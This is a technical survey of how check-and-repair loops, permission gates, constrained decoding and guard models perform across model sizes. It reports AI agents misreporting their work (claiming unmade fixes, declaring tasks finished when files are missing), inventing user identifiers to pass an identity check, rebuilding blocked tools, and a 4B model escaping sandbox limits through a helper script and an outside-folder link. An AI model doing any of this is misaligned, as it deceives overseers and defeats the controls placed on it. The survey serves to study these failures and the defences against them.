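Whole-answer rewriting does more damage on the larger model according to Claude's labels, but less according to GPT's. Either difference could be due to chance in samples this small, so it is unclear whether the damage grows or shrinks with size. It is much clearer that the damage is large, because whole-answer retry spoiled between 18 and 33 usable answers, while no strategy rescued more than 3 unusable ones in any row.

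One problem is that a model can pass a length check without writing anything worth reading. Yuan found answers that reached the required length with pleasantries and repeated sentences, and later removed both before counting.

In another test, Claude and GPT judged which answers a user could accept on 90 prompts that had triggered a repair on the 3B or 14B model. They saw the original and all three repaired versions with the sources hidden, and could select as many as they liked. Claude accepted at least one repaired version and rejected the original on 49 prompts, and did the reverse on 7. For GPT the split was 18 to 12, which could be due to chance. In this comparison the loop had three attempts and the model had one. Whole-answer retry alone beat the original 30 to 26 with Claude and lost 16 to 22 with GPT. So the loop can often produce an acceptable answer where the model alone didn't,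 but no single strategy does so reliably. Yuan also reports much more favourable splits (43 to 3 and 19 to 0) after rejecting every answer that was too short, a rule added after the labels were collected.

Whole-answer retry also increased generation time by 43% to 66%, almost entirely because of the rewrites. The checks took at most 0.035 seconds per prompt.

### Errors in the checker and false reports from the model

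Everything above assumes that the program measures correctly, and at first it often did not. An audit of 94 "violated" verdicts from the original checker, all on requests about structure such as the number of items or the presence of a title, found that only 30 were right. In 49 cases the checker had measured wrongly, for instance by not recognising a numbered list as a list, and in 15 the error came from the rules used to interpret the prompt. After corrections, the checker was right on 173 of 176 audited items, but these were the same items Yuan had used to find the faults.

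The reading rules also have limits. On two sets of sentences in unfamiliar wording, they caught 22 of 35 requests in the first and 32 of 38 in the second. In each set, they also mistook 6 of 40 trap sentences for requests. Missing a request leaves the user no worse off than without the loop. Seeing a request where there is none does more harm, because the model then rewrites an answer that had nothing wrong with it. A stronger model has more such answers that a rewrite could spoil.

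The effect of a faulty checker depends on the size of its error. In *Divide-Verify-Refine*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) built a similar loop for English prompts and deliberately made its counters inaccurate. With accurate counts, answers met a word limit 88% of the time, against 68% without the loop. When the count was off by 20 words, the rate was still 83%. For sentence limits, a counter off by four sentences eliminated the whole gain, as expected when the limits were only three to five sentences.

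A rewritten answer needs a second check because the model's own account of what it fixed can be wrong. In one of Yuan's experiments, the 7B model received a list of faults with target values and had to correct them and report on each. Of the 25 items it reported as fixed, 18 were not. In 13 of its 27 responses, it returned the report but left out the answer. Models also made false claims without being asked. One answer included a statement that it exceeded the required 501 characters when it had 438.

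Requests that no answer can satisfy cause a different failure. The reasoning model returned three empty answers after using its whole budget thinking about requests that were contradictory, very hard to meet or misread. The rules can detect many contradictions, but the loop does not yet ask the user to resolve them.

The study has one author and tests one model family, using only models no larger than 14 billion parameters, at reduced precision, in single-message conversations. One of its two AI annotators, Claude, also helped carry out the research. Outsiders can rescore the published answers but can't rerun the loop, because the reading rules, thresholds and repair templates are unpublished. The prompts are full of explicit requests, unlike most real prompts. In earlier reports, Yuan found almost no effect on samples of real Chinese conversations, mainly because few of the conversations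 contained anything to check.

### With and without outside feedback

The loop is older than this study. In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) had models check their answers with tools such as a search engine or a Python interpreter and then revise them. On maths problems about tables of data, the benefit grew with the size of the Llama 2 model by both measures.

| Llama 2 | Before | After | Points gained | Share of failures repaired |
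|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 36.3% | 41.0% | 4.7 | 7% |
| 13B | 38.7% | 48.1% | 9.4 | 15% |
| 70B | 59.0% | 75.0% | 16.0 | 39% |

The trend was much weaker on two other sets of maths problems, where no model gained more than 3 points. The kind of feedback probably explains the trend where it does appear. A character counter can establish that an answer is too long, but the interpreter only returns an error message or a number, and the model must work out whether that number answers the question. Larger models are better at this, so here size affects both finding the error and fixing it. When Gou and colleagues used an answer key to restrict revision to wrong answers, the 7B model's gain rose from 4.7 points to 19.

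Without an answer key, revision also spoils some correct answers. On a set of 1,319 school maths problems, revision with the interpreter fixed 117 of ChatGPT's 363 wrong answers and spoiled 41 of its 956 right ones. Results were erratic without the interpreter. ChatGPT still gained 4.5 points on the same problems, but text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, lost 1.8. Gou and colleagues also cite a much larger drop, from 71.3% to 26.7%, when OpenAI's Codex judged and revised its own programs.

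Zhang and colleagues compared kinds of feedback more systematically, using 1,000 instructions for each number of requirements from one to six. The table shows the share of six-requirement instructions that each of two Llama 3.1 models satisfied in full.

| Feedback | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No loop | 25.3% | 35.9% |
| The model's own critique | 25.7% | 36.1% |
| None, but code picks the best of several attempts | 36.3% | 50.7% |
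| Whether the whole answer passed | 37.2% | 52.1% |
| Which requirement failed | 43.2% | 61.3% |
| What is wrong and how to change it, with examples of past repairs | 49.6% | 64.2% |

Self-critique did not improve the answers at either size. When Zhang and colleagues asked the smaller models directly whether an answer met a requirement, the models were right 53% to 57% of the time, little better than chance. Specific feedback helped both sizes, and the 8B model with this feedback outperformed the 70B model without a loop. About half of the total gain came from making several attempts and letting code choose among them. Repeated attempts can therefore help more than Yuan's control suggests, provided there are enough of them and they vary.

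The two models gained about equally in points. The 8B model gained slightly more with one to five requirements, and the 70B model gained more with six. But the loop repaired a larger share of the 70B model's failures at every number of requirements, by 10 to 15 points. With three requirements, it repaired 45% of the 8B model's failures and 59% of the 70B model's. In Yuan's results, the share was flat across model sizes, though over a much narrower range of sizes.

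Some of the 70B model's advantage comes from catching errors rather than repairing them. In this loop, the governed model reads the instruction and chooses which tests to run. The 70B model chose exactly the right set 86% of the time, compared with 62% for the 8B model. Under fixed reading rules like Yuan's, the model doesn't do this task, which may be one reason his shares vary less with model size.

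A high share of repaired failures can also mean that the failures were easy to fix. On instructions with a single requirement, the loop repaired 78% of Mistral 7B's failures, compared with 60% for the much stronger 70B Llama. Mistral was particularly weak at avoiding commas. It followed that instruction only 24% of the time, but feedback that pointed to each comma raised this to 73%.

Zhang and colleagues found no loss of readability, fluency or coherence after repair. That finding and the damage in Yuan's samples can both be true, because the measures differ. A rewrite that drops half the useful content can still read smoothly, and automatic fluency scores would not reflect the loss.

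### Whether small models can use specific feedback

Models can easily act on a request about format once someone has pointed out the fault. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 harder problems, including bar-exam questions, essays and mathematics. Each problem had a checklist of about ten items, and an answer passed only if it met them all. The models had five turns. In the guided version, they were told after each turn which items they had missed. In the unguided version, they had to decide for themselves what to improve.

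| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, unguided | Fifth turn, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 0.5% | 0.2% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 2.6% | 1.6% | 44.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 5.8% | 5.2% | 53.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 6.2% | 3.7% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 70B | 6.5% | 6.6% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 69.7% |
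| Llama 3.1, 405B | 6.1% | 5.8% | 64.9% |

All these models failed more than 90% of the problems at first, so they had similar room to improve, and absolute and proportional gains follow the same pattern. Larger models make better use of specific feedback, with most of the improvement below about 14 billion parameters in the distilled family and below 70 billion in Llama. Unguided revision was nearly useless for every model in the test, including frontier ones, with no gain above 2.6 points.

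Parameter count again explains only part of the results. A newer Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, reached 89.5% with guidance, well above the 405B Llama. Feedback on a missed item could also reveal part of the solution, because Lee and colleagues had derived most of the checklists from reference answers. When models received feedback on only half of the checklist, they fixed most of the problems it covered and few of the others.

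Small models do better when the feedback narrows their options. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) ran 50 text-adventure games in which a validator rejected invalid moves. Their fullest feedback gave the location of the fault, the value the model had supplied and a list of admissible alternatives. Compared with raw error messages, it raised the success rate by 44 points for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model (95% interval 28–60) and 42 points for Llama 3.1 8B (28–56). Almost all of the gain disappeared without the list of alternatives. As in the chemistry check described earlier, the layer does most of the repair, and here the model only has to choose from the list.

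Feedback can make the smallest models more likely to repeat a mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measures how a failed attempt in the context changes what a model is likely to write next. For models of 135 and 360 million parameters, seeing the failed attempt and its result made the correct action more likely, but it made repeating the failed action even more likely, on every item. The paper finds the same pattern in a simulated workspace with twelve tools and in program repair with real Python error messages. The models were mostly copying text from the context, so it made little difference whether the message reported failure or success.

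Bigger, specialised models may have a milder form of the same problem. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), a study of formal theorem proving, found that error diagnostics gave no clear advantage over telling the model to try again. For DeepSeek-Prover, a model trained to write proofs, every prompt that included its failed proof lowered the success rate by 10 to 13 points compared with that instruction. A loop might therefore work better if it discarded the failed attempt and stated the target. Discarding the attempt is harder when the user wants a text shortened, because the model needs the text.

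Large models still have difficulty using feedback. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave large Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet up to ten attempts at each problem. After every wrong answer, another model that could see the solution explained the mistake without revealing the result. Detailed explanations helped much more than just saying the answer was wrong. On competition mathematics, they added 27 to 33 points for the Llama models. Even so, the best models finished 15 to 25 points below what they would have scored had they used all the feedback correctly. Most of the strongest model's remaining errors came from failing to apply clear and accurate explanations.

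## Hard limits on actions, formats and claims of completion

A gate lets nothing through until its test passes, so a forbidden action doesn't run, a malformed output isn't delivered, and a task that fails the test stays open. A check-and-rewrite loop, by contrast, usually delivers something even when the model can't fix its answer. Unlike a written procedure, a gate works even if the model misunderstands the rule or would otherwise ignore it.

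The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More*, built for an airline's booking system, check the name of the tool the model is trying to call, its arguments and the current database. They either permit the call or refuse it with a reason. In one test task, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent handled this correctly in all 16 runs with the gates and in at most 1 of 16 without them. Although the policy was in its instructions, the model relied on the customer's claims, which the gate checked against the booking record. Jin and colleagues' system adds a third outcome, asking the user to confirm, and applies its absolute bans before any ordinary rule.

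A gate protects equally well at any model size if its code is correct and covers every route to the action. Whether the task still gets done after the gate blocks an action depends on the model.

### Permission gates on weaker and stronger models

*Reason Less, Verify More* tested the same four gates on two OpenAI models whose sizes are unpublished but which differ widely in ability. Each model attempted each of 50 airline tasks from Tau2 five times.

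| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Success without gates | 29.6% | 61.2% |
| Success with gates | 42.0% | 71.6% |
| Runs with at least one refusal | 83 of 250 | 43 of 250 |
| Tasks where a gate fired: success without gates | 13.8% | 33.3% |
| Tasks where a gate fired: success with gates | 33.1% | 66.7% |

The gates intervened in about half as many runs with GPT-5.2 as with the weaker GPT-4o mini, but GPT-5.2's success rate rose almost as much. On tasks where a gate fired, the net gain equaled 22% of GPT-4o mini's failures and 50% of GPT-5.2's, which suggests that the stronger model was better at finding a permitted route after a refusal. On one task, GPT-4o mini repeatedly triggered the same gate and failed all five attempts. GPT-4o mini's gain was replicated in a second experiment with 15 new attempts per task. GPT-5.2's gain is less certain because its 95% interval runs from 0.4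 to 20.8 points and it has not been replicated.

Gates also differ in quality, and code enforces a wrong rule as reliably as a right one. An audit found that all 161 refusals by the cancellation gate were right, but 40 of the 42 refusals by a baggage gate blocked a call that the correct solution required.

A blunter gate helped weaker models and hurt stronger ones. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a gate that blocks any change to the records unless it can find a way to undo that change. They listed by hand which tools reverse which others. The gate scores each proposed action from 0 to 1 for how fully it can be reversed, and returns a fixed refusal for anything below 0.80. The table shows average task scores on Tau2, with 150 attempted runs per model in each condition.

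| Model | Airline, no gate | Airline, with gate | Change on airline | Change on retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 9B | 0.277 | 0.387 | +0.110 | −0.033 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 | 0.473 | +0.182 | +0.029 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.351 | 0.462 | +0.111 | −0.100 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.370 | 0.478 | +0.109 | −0.026 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.527 | 0.453 | −0.073 | −0.242 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.660 | 0.541 | −0.119 | −0.209 |

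Whether a model gained or lost from the gate depended on how well it did without it. The model that lost most on airline tasks has 27 billion parameters, less than a quarter as many as the model that lost second most. The accounting in the first section predicts that a gate with many false alarms will do more damage to models that do well unaided, because a model that is usually right proposes more good actions for the gate to block. Some of the pattern is an artefact, though, because a model that was unlucky in its ungated runs will appear to gain more from any change. Kang and colleagues warn against reading their trend lines as predictions, and they point out that a task score doesn't measure how much harm the gate prevented.

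Both experiments used airline tasks, and the strong models did better with one set of gates and worse with the other. This is probably because the gates differ in precision. The cancellation gate blocks only what the airline's policy forbids, whereas a gate on irreversible actions also applies to many that the customer asked for.

Two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, fared much worse in *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). As mentioned earlier, agents in this study rarely completed tasks safely even when a gate stopped most of their unsafe actions. When these two models completed a task unsafely, it was mainly because they had made up a user identifier to get past a mandatory identity check. A gate that checks only whether an identifier is present can't detect this.

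Hard limits also make frontier models less successful and more expensive. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks under restrictions enforced by the operating system. The agents could reach only a fixed list of websites, could write to only a few folders, and had no administrator rights. Nobody told them about the restrictions. Every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest rise in cost.

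Seven of the tasks became impossible under the restrictions. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, but agents rarely gave up. The share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%. On two tasks that Davidovich and colleagues examined closely, almost all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as rebuilding blocked tools from source code. They did not test small models, which often stop too soon instead.

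### Refusing to accept that the work is finished

Small models often announce that a task is done when the required files don't exist. Wang and Huang built the *Mingbird* harness to address this failure. Its finish gate rejects such claims and returns instructions for the next step. They compared Mingbird with three other open-source harnesses on four models and 18 tasks, such as cleaning a dataset or writing a user manual. They ran each combination once, and a program scored the resulting files from 0 to 1.

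| Harness | 2B | 4B | 12B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mingbird | 0.821 | 0.876 | 0.906 | 0.941 |
| goose | 0.271 | 0.801 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| opencode | 0.017 | 0.465 | 0.539 | 0.896 |
| agent-mini | 0.247 | 0.706 | 0.576 | 0.092 |
| Mingbird's lead over the best rival | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 95% interval for the lead | 0.38 to 0.71 | −0.04 to 0.21 | 0.03 to 0.27 | −0.09 to 0.19 |

Mingbird's lead over its rivals is very large with 2B models, and smaller and uneven with larger ones. With the first 2B model, 53 of the rivals' 54 runs stopped within two minutes, although they had at least 90, and 31 scored zero. The result was similar with a second 2B model, from the Qwen family, where Mingbird scored 0.779 and the best rival scored 0.239.

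Each column in the table is a different model, and the 35B one has only about 3 billion active parameters, so the table doesn't show how the benefit changes with size alone. Wang and Huang also found that the same set-up's score could vary by 0.33 to 0.40 from one run to the next, which is more than any of the leads among the models above 2B.

Mingbird also differs from its rivals in its prompts, tools and loop detection, so the table can't show how much the gates contribute. To measure that, Wang and Huang switched off five of the six completion checks and ran the 2B model three times on each of 18 new tasks. The average score fell from 0.861 to 0.710, so those checks added an estimated 0.152 (95% interval 0.064 to 0.246). They estimate that this is 12% to 45% of Mingbird's lead at 2B.

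The experiment wasn't repeated on larger models, so nobody knows whether the checks help them less. The only hint comes from single runs without the check that executes a task's own tests. On a bug-fixing task, removing that check lowered the 2B model's score from 1.0 to 0.571 and left the 4B model's unchanged. The scorer for that task used the same test file, so the check also showed the model how its work would be scored.

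Wang and Huang then tried the same idea as an instruction, giving every harness a prompt that told the model to re-read the task, verify each required file and continue if anything was missing. Mingbird's lead over its closest rival went from 0.518 to 0.520, and its other two leads didn't change detectably. By contrast, the 35B model did better on healthcare tasks with a one-sentence reminder to check its writes. Perhaps the larger model was better able to act on a reminder, but the tasks and harnesses also differed, and the 35B gain may have been chance.

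On nine of the original tasks, a later version of Mingbird with more mechanisms scored lower than the first version, by 0.126 with a 2B model (95% interval 0.024 to 0.303) and by 0.128 with a 4B model, where the interval includes zero. In one failed run, the model alternated between two tool calls until it ran out of steps, because the loop detector checked only for repetition of a single call.

Tests of individual mechanisms revealed other faults. One mechanism cut long command output to its last 2,500 characters, but in one task the error lines the model needed were about 4,600 characters from the end. The 2B model then invented three plausible error lines, and its average score on that task was 0.35, compared with 1.00 when the mechanism was off. Another mechanism rejected every Python script containing the word "format", which is harmless in Python but can erase a disk when typed as a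 system command.

These completion gates make a model finish its work but don't make the work safe. Mingbird has separate limits meant to keep the agent from damaging the computer it runs on. In an exploratory adversarial test, the 2B model got past these limits in 3 of 44 cases and the 4B model in 14 of 44. The 4B model's methods included a helper script and a link to a folder outside its permitted area. Limits with gaps may therefore protect less as a model becomes more capable, because it can get through more of the gaps.

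### Code that takes over part of the decision

In a chess competition between AI models, 78% of the losses by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came from illegal moves. In *AutoHarness*, a Google DeepMind study, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Flash write its own code to block illegal moves in each of 145 text-based games. Flash wrote a function to test whether a move was legal, then revised it about 14 times on average, using feedback from the game on the function's errors. During play, the code rejected illegal moves and prompted the model again with a warning. In new test games, the finished code allowed no illegal moves.

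With this gate, Flash beat the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56.3% of matches across 16 two-player games and lost 38.2%. Across 16 one-player games, Flash's average reward was 0.745 with the gate and 0.673 without it, compared with 0.707 for Pro. These results show that a gate can make up for a difference in model size, but they don't show that smaller models gain more from one, because Pro played without a gate. A fair test would give Pro the same code.

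Lou and colleagues also had Flash write programs that chose every move in the one-player games. No model ran during play, so the code replaced the model instead of governing it. These programs averaged 0.870, slightly above the 0.844 of GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, and cost almost nothing to run.

How much of a decision is moved into code can depend on the model. In *DemoEvolve* (Che, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent improved the harness around a fixed model playing Liar's Dice, a bluffing game in which players bid on hidden dice. The agent was free to move any part of the decision into code. For Qwen 3.5 4B, the selected harness largely bypassed the model. It calculated the chance that the opponent's bid was true, challenged if that was below 30%, and otherwise made the smallest legal raise that was at least 50% likely to be true. For GPT-5.4, the code handled the legal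 moves and probabilities, while the model kept some of the strategic judgement.

The average reward over all the pairings rose from 0.392 to 0.800. The finding about the division of labour is weaker, because it rests on a few harnesses that Che and colleagues chose to describe, not on a count of who made which decisions. But it fits the pattern at the 2B end of the Mingbird table, where the software supplied most of what the model lacked. This division also works only for decisions that a person or program can write down as rules.

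### Constrained decoding

Most gates test something the model has finished. Constrained decoding works earlier, while the model is still writing, and makes a badly formed output impossible. Suppose a calendar assistant must produce JSON, a text format that other programs can read, like this:

```json
{"attendee": "Leo", "duration_minutes": 30}
```

A schema (a formal description of the format) requires the duration to be a whole number of at least 1. Generation then goes as follows (the probabilities are invented).

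1. Before the model starts, the software converts the schema into a map of which tokens can legally come next at each point.
2. The model writes as far as `"duration_minutes": ` and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It gives 60% to a quotation mark, which would begin the text "30 minutes", 25% to `30`, 5% to `180`, and 10% to other tokens that the schema forbids here.
3. The software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero, which removes the quotation mark.
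4. It rescales the rest, so `30` now has 83% and `180` has 17%, and the model's next token comes from these.
5. The software moves to the next point on the map, where another digit or a closing brace is legal, and repeats the process until the object is complete.

The result always fits the schema, whatever the model's size. But the schema allows both `30` and `180`, so the procedure doesn't ensure that the meeting length is correct.

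*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) measured format and content separately on 14 tasks, such as extracting prices from a receipt. The constrained figures below are for XGrammar, one of the two decoding tools tested.

| Model | Valid format, free | Valid format, constrained | Content accuracy, free | Content accuracy, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
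| Qwen3 0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.771 | 0.986 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 92.9% | 100% | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The constraint fixed every format error, such as a price written as text instead of a number, but it could not add a missing step. One task required a web search followed by an email, and the 0.6B model only ever called the search, which the schema allowed. The 1B model made both calls and got full marks, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Each of the 14 tasks was worth about 7 points, so the small differences between the larger models mean little.

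In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) found that enforcing a schema can also make the content worse. Three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters solved short problems in arithmetic, logic and similar subjects. When the prompt only asked for JSON, 61.5% of outputs had a valid format and 19.7% contained the right answer. When the schema was enforced, all outputs were valid but 11.0% contained the right answer. However, many of the right answers in the first condition were inside broken JSON that a program couldn't have used. The share of outputs that were both right and usable fell from 12.0% to 11.0%.

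The average hides large differences between models. Ray also tested a 3B model, which makes it possible to compare three sizes in the Qwen2.5 family. (The first two figures in the second column come from adding Ray's reported losses to the constrained scores.)

| Qwen2.5 model | Right answers, JSON requested | Right answers, schema enforced | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.6% | 2.7% | 82% |
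| 1.5B | 31.7% | 11.7% | 63% |
| 3B | 39.0% | 23.7% | 39% |

The share of accuracy lost to the schema falls with model size, even when only usable answers count. SmolLM2, a 1.7B model from another family, instead gained accuracy from the schema because it was so bad at producing JSON unaided. Ray doesn't claim a scaling law, and three models from one family are not enough to establish one.

The loss probably occurred because the schema left no room for working out the answer. In a smaller experiment, models that solved the problem freely and then put the result into JSON were right 40.7% of the time, compared with 26.8% when they had to write the JSON directly. Most of Chavan's tasks involved arranging information more than calculating, which may be why the constraint did so little damage there.

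Ray's most striking result is harder to explain by a lack of working space. The 1.5B Qwen model turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Its format was valid every time, with or without the constraint, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% without the constraint to 48.0% with it. One constrained entry turned a 30-minute meeting into a 180-minute one. A calendar program would have accepted all 104 incorrect entries produced under the constraint, 102 of which had only the duration wrong. This looks more like a quirk in how this model and decoder handled one number than a general loss of ability.

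### Rules that need judgement

A gate can enforce a rule only if code can decide, from the proposed action and the available data, whether the action breaks it. A gate can enforce "No refund above $100 without approval", but for "Offer compensation when the complaint is reasonable" it can at most cap the amount. For this reason, *Reason Less, Verify More* excludes policies that depend on legal interpretation, ambiguous requests or human judgement. Completion gates have the same limit, since a program can confirm that a literature review exists and has ten references but not that it is good.

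Even when code can test a rule, someone has to write the rule correctly and think of all the cases. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another such system, treats its rules as an executable policy, with no proof that the policy is complete. It recommends testing the rules with scenarios that someone else has written. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems, found none whose enforcement had been proved correct.

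The survey counts a system as deterministic if it asks the user to decide each case. This brings judgement back in but interrupts the user. Having another model judge the action instead avoids the interruption, but the rule then holds only as often as that model judges correctly.

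## Whether larger guard models catch more

Developers usually use a guard model to enforce rules that code can't apply, such as "Don't help anyone plan a burglary". They have to choose the guard's size, whatever the size of the model it monitors. Larger guards usually score higher than smaller ones from the same family, but the gain ranges from zero to about 25 points. Size is a poor predictor of scores when comparing guards from different families.

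### How a guard reaches a verdict

Most guards are ordinary language models that a developer has trained further on examples of safe and unsafe text. The guard reads a prompt or an answer, often with a list of forbidden categories, and generates its verdict as text. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, set out the calculation for their own guard. The model gives a score to each of two possible first tokens, "safe" and "unsafe", and the software converts the scores *s* and *u* into a probability:

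**P(unsafe) = eᵘ / (eᵘ + eˢ)**

If *u* is 1.2 and *s* is 0.2, the probability is 0.73. The software compares this with a threshold set by the operator, blocking the text at a threshold of 0.5 and allowing it at 0.8. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text, without any change to the model.

Some guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Others are encoders, usually much smaller models that read the whole text in one pass and output a score.

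Testers measure a guard by running it on labeled texts. The table below shows results, scaled to 1,000 texts, for the 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard from *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026).

| | Guard flags it | Guard passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe text (547) | 459 | 88 |
| Safe text (453) | 208 | 245 |

- **Recall** is the share of unsafe texts that the guard flags: 459 of 547, or 84%.
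- **Precision** is the share of flagged texts that really are unsafe: 459 of 667, or 69%.
- The **false-positive rate** is the share of safe texts that the guard flags: 208 of 453, or 46%.
- **F1** combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.76, or 76 on the usual scale.

Harsh and colleagues rank guards by recall because they consider missing harmful text worse than a false alarm. This guard ranked first of 14, but it also flagged nearly half of the safe texts. F1 takes false alarms into account, but penalizes them only mildly when much of the test set is unsafe. A guard that flagged all 1,000 texts would have an F1 of 71, higher than eight of the 14 guards.

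### Larger and smaller guards from one family

Comparing guards that one developer has trained in a similar way at different sizes is the cleanest way to isolate the effect of size. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards, including five families with more than one size. Four small reasoning models, two of them edited to stop them refusing, responded to 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. The guards judged the prompts, the final responses and the reasoning traces, which are the working a model writes before it responds. Three larger models labelled everything by majority vote. The table shows F1 scores.

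| Guard | Size | Prompts | Reasoning traces | Final responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1B | 48.4 | 52.9 | 51.0 |
| | 8B | 73.1 | 63.1 | 66.0 |
| ShieldGemma | 2B | 49.4 | 53.9 | 50.4 |
| | 9B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 57.9 |
| PolyGuard | 0.5B | 83.5 | 65.9 | 68.7 |
| | 8B | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B | 85.5 | 71.8 | 81.5 |
| | 4B | 88.3 | 72.0 | 83.1 |
| | 8B | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
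| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6B | 88.2 | 76.6 | 81.7 |
| | 8B | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |

No family got worse as it got larger. In the three stronger families, size helped more on reasoning traces, which were the hardest texts to judge. YuFeng-XGuard gained nothing on prompts and 7.7 points on traces, and PolyGuard gained 7.6 and 16.7. Qwen3Guard shows the same pattern faintly, with gains of 3.0 and 3.9. A prompt is often short and its purpose plain, whereas a reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens and include harmful detail on the way to a refusal. A small guard probably finds it harder to keep track of all that. (Unsafe texts were also rarer among the traces, at 46% against 57% of prompts, but that would lower a good guard's F1 by only about two points.)

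The two weaker families instead gained more on prompts than on traces. Llama Guard 3 gained 24.8 points on prompts and 10.2 on traces, and ShieldGemma gained 11.1 and 5.1. Their smallest versions did badly even on prompts, which left plenty of room for improvement. Even the larger versions are weak here. The 8B Llama Guard scored about the same as flagging everything would have, which is a little over 70 on prompts and 63 on traces. So extra size seems to help most on judgements that the small guard can't yet make, which for a well-trained guard are the difficult ones.

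Wang and Li's tables, which cover older benchmarks of prompts and responses, give some further support. Enlarging ShieldGemma from 9 to 27 billion parameters raised its average F1 on English prompts from 72.0 to 72.1 and on English responses from 56.8 to 61.9. The largest version of Qwen3Guard scored 1.5 points higher than the smallest on prompts and 2.2 points higher on responses when both counted borderline cases as unsafe.

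### When the smaller guard comes out ahead

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, about two-thirds of them harmful. In the two model families where he tested two sizes of the same version, the smaller guard was more accurate.

| Guard | Overall accuracy | Harmless prompts allowed | Harmful prompts caught |
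|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 59.9% | 64.1% | 57.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 48.4% | 97.3% | 21.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 62.4% | 94.3% | 44.9% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 54.7% | 95.9% | 32.2% |

Young calls this inverse scaling and suggests that smaller guards may overfit less to their training data. A simpler explanation for Llama Guard is that the 1B version flags far more prompts, both harmful and harmless. This helps its accuracy here because 65% of the prompts are harmful, so a guard that flagged every prompt would have been 65% accurate, better than either version. If harmless and harmful prompts counted equally, the two versions would score almost the same, at 60.9% and 59.6%.

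The mix of harmful and harmless prompts matters even more in ordinary use, where most prompts are harmless. Suppose a service receives 1,000 prompts, 50 of them harmful, and both guards perform as they did in Young's test. The 1B guard would catch 29 harmful prompts and wrongly flag 341 harmless ones. The 8B guard would catch 11 and wrongly flag 26. Neither result looks good, and which is better depends on how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm.

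ShieldGemma's reversal is harder to dismiss, because the two sizes allowed about the same share of harmless prompts and the smaller one still caught more harmful ones. But the smaller guard was very sensitive to the wording of the instructions around each prompt. Its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven templates, a spread nearly three times its lead over the 9B version, which Young didn't test across the templates. ShieldGemma also passed too much in Young's test and flagged too much in Wu and colleagues' test, so the set-up evidently affects it a good deal.

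Smaller guards also scored higher on parts of the hardest adversarial subset in *TRACE*. On reasoning traces, PolyGuard's F1 fell from 38.2 at 0.5B to 15.3 at 8B, and Llama Guard 3's fell from 44.6 at 1B to 1.9 at 8B, while YuFeng-XGuard's rose from 5.5 to 38.9. Both ShieldGemma models had the best score, 55.5. Their scores on this subset were identical to two decimal places for prompts, traces and responses, as they would be if both had flagged everything. A high F1 on this subset may therefore reflect indiscriminate flagging more than skill at detection.

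### Thresholds

Several guards let the operator decide how cautious to be, and that decision can matter more than the guard's size. Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, unsafe or controversial. Controversial text counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. Wang and Li report F1 for both modes on ToxicChat and Aegis, two public sets of prompts.

| Qwen3Guard | ToxicChat, strict | ToxicChat, loose | Aegis, strict | Aegis, loose |
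|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 65.1 | 77.7 | 90.8 | 76.9 |
| 4B | 69.5 | 82.8 | 90.8 | 76.3 |
| 8B | 68.9 | 82.8 | 91.4 | 76.0 |

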